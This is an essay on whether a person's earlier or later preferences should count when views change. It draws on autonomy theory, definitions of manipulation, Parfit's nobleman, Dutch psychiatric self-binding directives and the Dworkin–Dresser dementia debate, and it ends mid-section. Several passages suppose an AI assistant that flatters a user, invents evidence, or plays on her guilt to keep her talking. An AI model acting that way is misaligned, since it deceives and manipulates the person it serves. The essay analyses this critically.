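# Preference stability and autonomy: whether a person's future views should be protected from a persuasive AI system

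## Preferences, persuasion and autonomy: the question and its terms

People's values change over their lifetimes, and other people have always influenced those changes. Conversational AI systems now influence them too, on a very large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. When a person's earlier and later preferences conflict, someone has to decide which to act on. Philosophers and doctors worked on that problem long before chatbots existed. AI adds a participant that can help cause the conflict and may then have to act on one side of it.

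Suppose a woman named Ruth gives a fifth of her salary to a charity that hands out mosquito nets. In January she tells an AI assistant that this is the conviction she most wants to live by, and asks it to help her keep to it. She talks with the assistant most evenings for a year, about money, her job and her ageing parents. By December she thinks she has been neglecting her family for the sake of strangers. She asks the assistant to cancel the monthly transfer, and says she is glad to have changed. Nobody forced her to change her mind, but most of the conversations that led her to do so were with the assistant she had asked to help her keep giving.

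### What protecting her views could mean

Someone might naturally complain that the assistant failed to protect Ruth's views. This could mean that the assistant should have preserved their content, so that Ruth would still hold in December the views she held in January. Or it could mean that the assistant should have protected the process by which she formed her later views from corruption, whatever she ended up thinking.

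An assistant trying to preserve the content of Ruth's views would remind her of her January reasons whenever she wavered, and might refuse to cancel the transfer. An assistant trying to protect the process by which she forms her views would give her the case for and against, make clear when it was arguing for a side, and accept either outcome. These aims can also conflict. An assistant could keep her convictions stable by silently leaving out every good argument against giving, but this would corrupt how she forms them. Stable views are therefore not evidence that she formed them well. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems often produce answers that match a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy, so Ruth could have ended the year unchanged because the assistant kept telling her she was right.

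People have preferences about what they will want and about how they come to want it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call the first kind "meta-preferences" and the second "preference-change preferences". In January Ruth may want to still be generous when she is fifty. She may also want nobody to talk her out of it by playing on her guilt. Both are higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about her own preferences. An assistant can satisfy one kind while violating the other, for example by frightening her into staying generous.

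None of this settles whom the assistant should obey in December. That takes a view about which of her preferences are authoritative, meaning the version that others, or Ruth herself, ought to act on when versions conflict. There are five candidates:

- Her earlier preferences, because she formed them before the influence began and asked for help in keeping them.
- Her current preferences, whatever they are at the moment of decision, because she is the one now asking.
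- Her later preferences, because she will have to live with the outcome once the change is complete.
- Her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and had reflected longer or better.
- Some weighted combination, in which both her earlier and her later self count for something.

"Earlier self" and "later self" are only names for Ruth before and after the change. They do not imply that there are two people.

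Following Ruth's current preferences looks like the modest choice, and most services work that way. Under this rule, the assistant would support the giving in January and end it in December. An assistant that changes what Ruth wants therefore changes its own instructions, and the rule provides no grounds for objecting, however the change came about.

### Preferences, beliefs and values

A preference ranks one option above another. Here the word also covers the values behind that ranking, but not beliefs about facts. Franklin and colleagues describe this as a contrast between mental states about how the world ought to be and mental states about how it is.

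Beliefs and values work together to produce a ranking, so a change in beliefs alone can reverse it. Suppose Ruth is choosing between the net charity and one that runs clinics, and all she cares about is preventing deaths. The value she puts on a gift is then

value of gift = (probability that it prevents a death) × (value of preventing a death).

A donor values preventing a death at 1. She thinks her yearly gift has a 0.8 chance of preventing a death through bed nets and a 0.5 chance through clinics, so she prefers nets. Then she reads in a good study that most families in the region leave the nets in the packet. She lowers her estimate for nets to 0.3 and now prefers clinics, though she still values preventing a death at 1.

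Ruth's two selves do not really disagree in this case, because her earlier self would also switch if she saw the same study. The conflict is harder when the two would still disagree after agreeing on all the facts. It therefore matters why Ruth wants to cancel the transfer. She may have learned what her father's care will cost, which is a fact, or she may now give strangers less weight than she used to, which is a change of values. A year of conversation can easily do both, and she may not be able to tell afterwards which one changed her mind. Unchanged values also don't prove that she was treated honestly, because an assistant that invented the study about the nets would have reversed her preference without changing her values.

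It is difficult to tell these cases apart from outside. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and recommender systems do much the same with clicks. But Franklin and colleagues report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved formally in 2018 that an observer cannot infer both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behaviour without adding normative assumptions. Someone who sees only that Ruth cancelled the transfer cannot tell whether she has new values or has given in to what she still regards as a temptation. Asking her helps only to a degree, because people misreport their preferences and the wording of a question affects the answer.

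Higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own desires, help clarify this. For example, a man can have racist instincts and want to be rid of them. Franklin and colleagues sensibly hold that a higher-order preference should not always win, since a faint wish to be a different sort of person should not automatically override something the person wants very much.

### Whether the new values are her own

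Ruth endorses her December values. Whether her endorsement gives them authority depends on what makes a value one's own, which is the central dispute about autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. Ruth was free all year to give or to stop, but the origin of her wish to stop is in doubt.

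The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of an adult who can speak for herself, from an ideal of full authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy is what protects people from being overruled for their own good, and Ruth has it in both January and December. Showing that her December values fall short of the ideal would therefore not by itself entitle anyone to refuse her request.

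Harry Frankfurt explained ownership by the structure of a person's desires. People have first-order desires, such as for a drink or a new car, and second-order desires about those desires. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for a person's wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. If that desire does move her, and she identifies with it wholeheartedly, she acts freely. Course notes from Pomona College describe the two cases he contrasts with this, the unwilling addict, whose craving moves him to act although he does not want it to, and the "wanton", who has no second-order volitions for his will to match. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, and later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

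Suppose a technician reaches into Ruth's brain one night in June and installs her December values. If he installs only the desire to keep her money, Frankfurt's account gives the answer most people would want. Ruth wakes up wanting to cancel the transfer but dislikes wanting it, so she is in the addict's position. But the technician could also install approval of that desire. Ruth would then want to cancel, want that desire to move her, and have no reservations about either, so she would pass Frankfurt's test. Requiring a third-order preference to endorse the second-order one wouldn't help, because he could install that too, along with any higher-order preference. The problem also arises outside thought experiments. Several critics of Frankfurt's approach have argued that when someone has been oppressed or manipulated, her reflective judgements about herself may be as tainted as her everyday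 choices.

The word "identify" is also a problem. If it only means acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, the addict can do that. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too strict, since most people have traits that are plainly theirs but that they do not much like. Partly in response, Gerald Dworkin stopped requiring people to identify with their desires and required only that they be able to ask whether they do.

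John Christman and Alfred Mele looked instead at how a person came to have her desires. Roughly, Christman's test is whether Ruth would reject a value because of how it arose, if she considered its history. The June technician's change would probably fail, since most people who learned that someone had installed their convictions overnight would want the old ones back, or would at least stop trusting the new ones. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2020) also stresses that a person's endorsement of a value must not come about under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. This excludes a Ruth who approves of the change because the technician has also removed her capacity to question it.

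The historical test does not exclude every kind of manipulation. Suppose he leaves her powers of reflection alone but changes the standard she reflects with, so that she now thinks the origin of a conviction doesn't matter as long as the conviction is right. She thinks clearly about the night in June and finds nothing to object to. The historical test then counts her as autonomous, for much the same reason that Frankfurt's did. The historical account is still the better guide for a case like Ruth's, because there may be a record of her year of conversations that other people can examine, while there is no record of wholeheartedness.

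One possible repair is to let Ruth's earlier self judge the process, since nobody had yet tampered with her. She would have a say over how her values may change, but no veto over the values she ends up with. But other people influenced her earlier standards too. Perhaps her parents gave a tenth of their income to the church and praised her for copying them.

Philosophers who defend relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that nobody forms values alone. People reflect in a language they did not invent, and they learn from parents, friends and institutions what is worth reflecting on. If autonomy required values free from outside influence, nobody would have it. It cannot even require the ability to step back from all of one's attachments at once. On a more modest view, people need to be able to question their commitments piecemeal and change those from which they feel deeply alienated.

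Some relational theorists hold that good relationships help to cause autonomy, and others that they are part of what autonomy is. Several emphasise self-trust, which other people can strengthen or weaken. On this view, an assistant that taught Ruth to doubt every judgement she made without it would damage her autonomy, even if its advice were excellent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two fair objections: people escaping from slavery trusted their own judgement although the society around them denied their standing, and a brash teenager may trust his own judgement far more than it deserves. These cases show that self-trust can survive without social support and does not guarantee good judgement. But the basic relational claim survives them, and it rules out the simplest answer to Ruth's problem, which is to object to the assistant influencing her at all. Whether its influence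 is objectionable depends on what kind of influence it is.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's mind through any kind of communication. Rational persuasion does this with reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes manipulation as a way of influencing behaviour that is distinct from both rational persuasion and coercion and that, unlike rational persuasion, seems morally troubling. Manipulation has proved hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) covers many rival definitions, most of which face clear counterexamples.

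In an influential proposal, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of how it works on her and could not easily become aware. This definition covers an assistant that opens every answer about money with a story of a donor who came to regret giving. It also covers the surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate when he wants consent and would have mentioned a 10% death rate if he did not. It does not cover nagging, guilt trips or peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulative but which are hard to miss. For example, if the assistant told Ruth every evening that her mother must be lonely, she would easily see how it was influencing her.

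Others say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that covers subliminal messages and hypnosis, at least as they are popularly imagined, but almost nothing that happens in a conversation. Joseph Raz says more loosely that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This is close to what protecting the process is meant to prevent, but it leaves open what perverts a process. If any non-rational influence does, then putting a graphic warning on a cigarette packet is manipulative, and so is wearing a suit to an interview. Massimo Renzo denies that manipulators bypass reason at all. In his view, they exploit the target's reasoning to make her respond badly to the reasons she has.

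A third approach, from Joel Rudinow, defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target. This covers the invented study about the nets, and also the nightly remarks about Ruth's mother if the assistant has picked up that Ruth is prone to guilt. But the definition doesn't explain what lying and pressure have in common. Robert Noggle answers that both work by inducing a mistake. The person either adopts a faulty belief or emotion, or gives way and acts against her better judgement.

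Many of these definitions depend on what a manipulator intends, which makes them awkward to apply to AI. Suppose the developers of Ruth's assistant trained it to keep people talking, and it settled on guilt about family because that kept her talking. Perhaps nobody intended that. One could then say either that manipulation needs no intention or that Ruth was not manipulated, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, many readers will probably find both answers unappealing. Michael Klenk suggests that manipulators are negligent, in that they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals any reasons to the target. A related idea is to blame designers who took too little care to keep manipulative methods out. These two ideas seem more useful for a case like Ruth's, because one can investigate what the developers selected for and what they checked.

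Manipulation can also preserve the values a person started with. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into holding firm. Most people would think the friend justified, all things considered, but it still seems that he should have used an honest method if he had one. Similarly, an assistant that kept Ruth giving by playing on her fears would have preserved her convictions but wronged her, though less seriously than if it had manipulated her into abandoning them.

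In their assessment of AI, Bengio and colleagues use a hidden-influence definition of manipulation: influencing someone to achieve a goal without her full awareness or understanding. They describe rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that someone authentically endorses her new beliefs. They call the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. They also report that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI systems, which makes effects on autonomy hard to measure.

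Part of the difficulty lies in the definitions. In the same assessment, values are authentic when they are a person's own and do not result from manipulation or deception. So to judge whether the assistant persuaded Ruth honestly, an observer has to ask whether her endorsement is authentic, which depends on whether the assistant manipulated her. Anne Barnhill has suggested making progress without settling the definition of manipulation, by identifying the specific feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is objectionable. For Ruth, this means asking whether the assistant told her anything false, what it left out, whether it appealed to her guilt, and whether she could have noticed.

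## Holding people to their earlier values: Parfit's nobleman and psychiatric self-binding

When Ruth asked the assistant to help her keep giving, she was trying to settle in January what she would do in December. Philosophers often discuss such attempts through a story that the British philosopher Derek Parfit told in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking for her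 consent is only his later self.

She promises, but by middle age his ideals have faded. He asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Parfit thought she might well feel that he had not released her, and that agreeing would betray the young man she married.

### Why she might still owe it to the younger man

Anyone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it, but there are exceptions. If a friend makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, his begging does not release you, because addiction clouds his judgement. (Someone might ask an AI assistant to refuse her later orders of unhealthy food for the same reason.) Parfit says the same of extreme stress or pain, and of Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. But most people think that someone of sound mind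 can always release others from any promise they made to him. Parfit retold the nobleman's story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and compared it to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

Parfit asks readers to suppose that the wife accepts all this and does not doubt that her husband is thinking clearly. She can then keep refusing him only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit's theory of personal identity provides such a sense. He held that a person's survival over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, with no deeper fact. The psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention and keeping a character trait, can be stronger or weaker. He compared people to nations. Once a historian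 knows which institutions and peoples survived the Norman Conquest, there is nothing left to discover about whether a nation ended in 1066. Similarly, it can be more accurate to describe one long life as a series of selves.

The argument then goes like this:

1. Only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it.
2. What matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees.
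3. When the connections between two parts of a life are weak enough, one can treat them as an earlier and a later self, and owe something to one that one does not owe to the other.
4. The wife made her promise to the young socialist, who regarded his ideals as essential to him.
5. Now that the ideals have gone, the man asking her is a later self, and the young man no longer exists.
6. So he cannot release her, just as nobody can release someone from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

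Parfit suggested that the wife might reasonably see things this way. He thought his theory of identity made such conclusions more plausible without entailing them, and that she might feel she had obligations to two different people. He also saw that people could use talk of selves as an excuse. If a man says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, others can more plausibly reply that he did it. The wife is not making excuses, because she sincerely believes that the man she loved has gone. But her husband, who presumably remembers signing the document, may just as sincerely believe that he is still that man.

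### Replies to the argument

The husband can reply that he is one man and that she made the promise to him. Simon Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) shows that this reply has some force even on Parfit's theory. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole young man, not only to the socialist in him. If connectedness comes in degrees, he should keep some power to release her. Beck adds that she has also changed over some twenty years, so her own promise should have weakened. He even argues that she is now a widow, and that marriage vows end when a spouse dies.

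Beck's more damaging objection is about the land. Parfit grants some force to the claim that people can bind only their present selves. But the estates will belong to the older man, so the young man is binding someone else when he signs them away. If the two selves are separate enough that the older man cannot release his wife from her promise, they also seem separate enough that the young man cannot give away the older man's property. Ruth's pledge has the same weakness, because the December transfer comes out of the salary she earns that month.

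Much of the story's appeal also depends on which ideals the young man holds. In the 1984 version he calls the man he may become his "corrupted" later self, a word missing from the 1973 version, and many readers will agree that the peasants should have the land. Suppose instead that he starts out as a reactionary, makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and becomes a socialist in middle age. The argument is the same, but few people would want her to keep the promise. Parfit himself saw no general reason to expect people's values to get better or worse over time. Some people grow wiser, and others lose their judgement, like the poets who make worse choices for each new edition of their selected poems.

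Parfit concluded that a rational person gives priority to the values he accepts now. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those future values worthless, he need not give them equal weight. The older man may discount the values of his youth for the same reason. So it can be rational for the nobleman to bind himself when young and to try to get free later, and neither fact settles what his wife should do.

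A compromise would be to count both selves equally, since one's present values may be mistaken. Parfit answered that if the nobleman should give weight to his earlier values for this reason, he should give the same weight to the values of anyone else who is as likely to be right. This seems correct, so a weighted combination of Ruth's January and December preferences would need some other justification, such as fairness to people who had relied on her pledge.

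The wife also made a promise, and most of her obligation comes from it. If the young man had only told her he hoped to give the land away, she might have been sad to see him drop the idea, but she would hardly have thought it her duty to stop him. The story is therefore weak evidence that past preferences have authority of their own.

### Ideals and tastes

Even without a promise, people seem to have reason to honour some of their past preferences but not others. Parfit explains part of this difference by noting that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. Desires for things we expect to enjoy are normally like this, because once the desire has gone, nobody would benefit from satisfying it.

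Other desires are not conditional on their own persistence. Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions, and strongly wanting her to succeed, while knowing that he will soon stop thinking about her. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. Ideals usually work like this too. The young nobleman wants the peasants to have the land even if he later stops wanting it, so losing the desire does not cancel it as it would cancel a conditional one. This is why ignoring someone's past ideals can look like a betrayal in a way that ignoring their past taste in food does not.

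But it is doubtful that even unconditional desires give a person reasons once he has lost them. Parfit imagines working and paying for fifty years to save Venice, then losing interest because of a new passion, with only a few years left to live. Suppose every desire counts in proportion to its strength and duration. A wish to save Venice with a strength of 10 for 50 years scores 500, while the desires he could satisfy with the saved money, with a strength of 10 for 5 years, score 50. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he will never again want to pay. Parfit also reports that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later came to prefer something else. He then stopped wanting to write poems, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile, and most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason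 to write them.

Parfit thinks that someone who loses an ideal because he has changed his mind can rationally ignore the old desire, since it rested on a judgement he now rejects, unless he regards the change as a corruption. So when a preference rests on an ideal, the earlier self can say that he wanted the outcome regardless of how he would later feel, but the later self can reply that the earlier one was wrong. The nobleman's ideals could fade in two ways. If he now thinks socialism is a mistake, he has a reason to disregard his youthful plan. If he still thinks the peasants ought to have the land but has grown used to the idea of being rich, his own present judgement favours the plan, and his wife's refusal is closer to keeping the cigarettes from a smoker.

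### Psychiatric self-binding in the Netherlands

Some psychiatric patients make an arrangement much like the nobleman's. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a patient asks doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she refuses at the time. According to a German study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, patients write these directives with their treatment team, and unlike other advance directives, they cannot be revoked in the circumstances they were written for.

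Such directives suit illnesses in which a person's capacity to make her own decisions about treatment comes and goes. The usual example is bipolar disorder, which brings episodes of mania and depression. During mania, people may take serious risks or spend a lot of money while refusing help. Matthé Scholten of Ruhr University Bochum (2023) points out that the law generally permits compulsory treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, but social and financial damage that patients later regret often occurs before that point. Gergel and Owen (2015) write in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that letting trusted people enforce treatment can seem the most rational course to someone who knows from experience what her mania does, even though it may be traumatic.

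The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding since 2008. The original act (Staatsblad, 2006) let hospitals admit and treat patients who were not willing at the time if they had declared themselves willing while competent. A new law on compulsory mental health care replaced it in 2020 and kept the arrangement.

Suppose a man named Pieter has had four manic episodes and wants to limit the damage from a fifth. While he is well, he and his psychiatrist write a directive stating which signs should lead to treatment and what the treatment should be. He might ask doctors to admit him once he has slept three hours a night for four nights and begun to empty his savings account. He can also add preferences, such as which hospital to avoid. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed Dutch professionals, including psychiatrists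 and nurses who draft directives with patients, a psychiatrist who had assessed patients' capacity for this purpose, and medical directors who review and approve the directives.

When the signs appear and Pieter refuses help, his doctors need legal authorisation before they can act on the directive. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, describe the regular procedure for compulsory care. A public prosecutor starts preparing a petition and appoints a medical director, who appoints an independent psychiatrist to examine the patient and a care manager to propose a treatment plan. A civil judge then decides whether the patient has a mental disorder, whether it creates a risk of harm to him or others, and whether the proposed care is proportionate and a last resort. The directive matters most to the question of harm. A psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues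 that one patient had described criteria for treatment that he would meet before reaching the normal legal threshold.

Most of their 21 interviewees, seven of whom were patients, saw greater autonomy as the main benefit. A psychologist described a patient whose directive asked for medication as soon as possible. Previously she could delay it by appealing, and the wait sometimes doubled the length of her stay. A policy expert said that merely having a directive had given some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. But every patient in the study had chosen to make a directive, and the researchers reached them through professionals who also worked with directives. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what people hope to gain than of how often directives go wrong. Interviewees also worried that patients and staff too rarely evaluate and update directives,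 so Pieter's fifth episode might trigger one that he no longer agreed with when he was last well.

In practice, few Dutch patients complete a directive, and doctors rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. Complicated procedures are part of the reason. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) argued that too many detailed rules threatened the empowerment of patients, and Nauta and Meynen report that critics have called the 2020 law a "bureaucratic monster". Each check makes doctors less likely to override a patient who is thinking clearly, but it also takes time, and the directive is meant to let doctors act early.

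Dutch law doesn't treat all earlier wishes alike, either. Patients can also refuse treatment in advance, but *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that doctors can override a refusal if the patient meets the criteria for involuntary treatment. So if Pieter agrees in advance to take medication, that decision is more secure than an advance refusal would be. This suggests that the law relies partly on a judgement about what is good for patients, not only on respect for what they wanted when well.

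### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest study of patients' views is *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), which used a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed in October 2017 to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Over six weeks, 1,131 patients and carers completed it, a response rate of 5.61%. The analysis covers the 932 who reported a clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% said it was definitely or probably a good idea for people to state that they want their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode, 13% were undecided and 10% said it was not.

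These figures probably overstate support among patients generally. People who already cared about planning ahead were more likely to answer, and the respondents were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question began with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. It also didn't mention force, so someone could answer yes while thinking of a plan to stay at home. Still, the survey shows that many people with the illness want this option.

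The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 respondents gave in their own words. Of these respondents, 82% were in favour, a higher share than in the whole survey because undecided respondents were less likely to give usable reasons. Among people with a definite view, the share in favour was 89% in the whole survey and 88% among those who gave reasons.

Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits (58) or benefits such as empowerment and autonomy (36). Some sounded much like Parfit's nobleman. One wrote of being "a different person" when depressed or manic, and another did not want anyone to listen to her when she was unwell. Experience of compulsion was more common among supporters, 36% of whom reported having been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of the 65 opponents.

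About half of the opponents raised practical problems, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the plan. Forty percent said their thinking during an episode was, or could be, valid. One enjoyed being manic, felt happy and productive, and believed that mania moved life on in important ways. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

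The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also opposes compulsion. It calls for an end to involuntary treatment and to assessments of mental capacity, although it supports people's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues think their results challenge this position. They are right that a complete ban would take away something many patients want, but majority support cannot settle whether doctors may use force on a particular patient who objects.

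### Losing capacity and changing one's mind

Pieter's directive has a justification that the nobleman's deed lacks. Mania is a recognisable state that Pieter has been in before, and he can describe its early signs. He also expects to come out of it. His views change during an episode, but afterwards they are roughly what they were before. The nobleman's ideals fade and do not return, so if his wife refuses to let him revoke the deed, he may well resent that until he dies.

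The two men also differ in what they know. Pieter has been both well and manic when he writes his directive. The young nobleman has never been middle-aged or rich, so he is guessing how the world will look to him then. The older nobleman has held both views and can compare them. If experience of both states gives a person's judgement authority, it supports Pieter's judgement when he is well and the nobleman's after he has changed his mind.

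Supporters of self-binding often appeal to the thanks that patients give afterwards. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified, and some of their own respondents described great relief at having survived a suicidal episode. But thanks alone are weak evidence, since the technician who installed new values in Ruth could have installed gratitude as well. Pieter's thanks count for more because they match what he thought before the episode. Supporters of directives written before dementia cannot appeal to such thanks, because the patient does not recover.

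None of this works if other people can infer incapacity just from disliking a decision. Parfit notes that the wife might take her husband's change of mind as proof that he can no longer make considered judgements, in which case no change of mind could ever count. Some survey respondents came close to this reasoning when they said they make unwise or wrong decisions during an episode. The test has to be how a person is deciding, for example whether Pieter can understand that his savings will run out. Someone other than the people who want to hold him to the directive should apply the test. The independent psychiatrist in the Dutch procedure at least partly fills that role.

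Self-binding is hardest to justify early in an episode. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that doctors would usually enforce such contracts when the patient is most likely still legally competent. Most of the British respondents seemed to assume that severe illness brings a clear loss of capacity, and only 12 of the 565 raised the difficulty of confirming that loss. On his fourth night of little sleep, Pieter may still understand everything his doctor tells him. If she admits him then, she is overriding a competent man for the sake of what he wanted earlier, as the nobleman's wife does. Her justification is a well-founded prediction that he will soon lose capacity and later be glad that she acted. The weaker that prediction is, the more his case resembles the nobleman's. For the respondent who valued being manic, the prediction may simply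 be wrong.

By these standards Ruth should get her way in December. She has not lost capacity, nobody expects her to return to her January views, and she has now lived with both sets of views. But Ruth's assistant may have helped to change her views, whereas the nobleman's wife and Pieter's doctor did not help to cause the changes they had to respond to.

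## Dementia and the earlier directive

Once Pieter's mania has passed, he can tell his doctors whether they were right to treat him, but people with advanced dementia do not recover to make that judgment. Some of them seem to enjoy a life they once dreaded. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik got to know as a medical student. She seemed to read her mystery novel in random order and seemed unable to remember people's names. Firlik came to think her one of the happiest people he had ever known, though he had not expected much happiness in such a life.

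The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the case harder in *Life's Dominion* (1993) by imagining that Margo, while fully competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure but which will kill her if untreated. Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

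### Dworkin's case for following the directive

Dworkin distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. People have an experiential interest in things they enjoy for how they feel. Bae's example, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, is a casual golfer who plays because she likes it and does not think people who dislike golf are making a mistake. People have a critical interest in whatever makes their lives genuinely better or worse, such as raising their children well. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* points out that parents willingly give up sleep to do this.

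Margo's pleasure in her novel is an experiential interest, while her earlier wish not to live on with dementia was a critical interest, because it concerned what sort of life she would have led. Dworkin held that she can no longer form critical interests, but that the ones she formed earlier still count. If so, antibiotics would give her more pleasant days but make her life as a whole worse by her own standard. Following the directive would then be good for her and respect her autonomy.

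Dworkin set out the argument from autonomy in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), before he wrote about Margo. He asked why anyone should respect a decision that is bad for the person making it. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. On that view, directives carry little weight, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin rejected this answer because we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them, such as smoking when they would rather quit. He thought the point of autonomy was to let people shape their lives by their own values.

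On Dworkin's account, a person has a right to autonomy if she has a general capacity to run her life by a reasonably coherent set of values. Someone with serious dementia has lost that capacity, even if she can still make some decisions. But while she was competent, she could decide how doctors should treat her later, and that decision keeps its authority after she loses the capacity to revise it. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.

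Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions and later begs for one when he needs it to live. Dworkin thought that if the man is competent, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled once he recovered, Dworkin thought that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin concluded that the difference lies in the man's capacity to change his mind.

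This shows that capacity matters, but not that losing it is enough to give the earlier decision authority. The deranged Witness would return to his old convictions, as Pieter does, and would then feel wronged, whereas Margo will never return to hers. Dworkin did not test a case like Margo's, in which the person never regains capacity, so someone could consistently refuse the Witness a transfusion and give Margo antibiotics.

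Dworkin admitted that his view had "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that she refused in advance, in his view her right to autonomy requires doctors to deny it. They might treat her anyway out of humanity, but they would be overriding her autonomy. He also limited the right to people who had made a decision about the circumstances they are now in, so a family's guess at what the patient would have wanted, based on her habits, does not count.

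Dworkin also assumed that the patient is the same person she was before her illness, and conceded that many of his arguments fail if she is not. On Parfit's theory, the connections between Margo before and after her illness may be so weak that her directive looks like a decision about someone else.

### Dresser's reply

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser puts the present patient first. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Margo no longer has any view about how her life as a whole should go, but she has an interest in comfort, company and her book, and antibiotics serve all three. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a blunt statement of this kind of view, that it is "nonsense to claim" that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe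 mental impairment.

Dresser also doubts that directives deserve so much trust. The person signing has never had dementia and may imagine only fear and humiliation. Even Firlik, a medical student, misjudged such a life until he met someone living it. A competent patient who finds her illness more bearable than she feared can change her mind, but Margo cannot, so any mistake she made when she signed stays in force. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser argued that these shortcomings and duties to protect people with disabilities justify limits on what directives can control.

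The complaint about information is a good reason to distrust many directives, but it does not apply when people know that they might be content. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, report that many people with euthanasia directives regard happily watching children's television as a nightmare, so telling them that they might enjoy it would not change their minds.

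To answer those people, Dresser has to rely on the claim that present interests come first. I find that claim persuasive for antibiotics but less persuasive as a general rule.

 

Most people would object if nurses dressed Margo up as a joke, even if she laughed along, because she would have hated it before she had dementia. Her earlier values therefore still seem to matter, but it is a much larger step to say that they justify letting her die of a curable illness while she is enjoying her life.

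### Jaworska's reply

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts more of Dworkin's framework, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* she disputes his claims that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. In her view, what matters is whether a patient can still value things. *Who decides now?* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Justice, explains this as the ability to care about something in a lasting and meaningful way.

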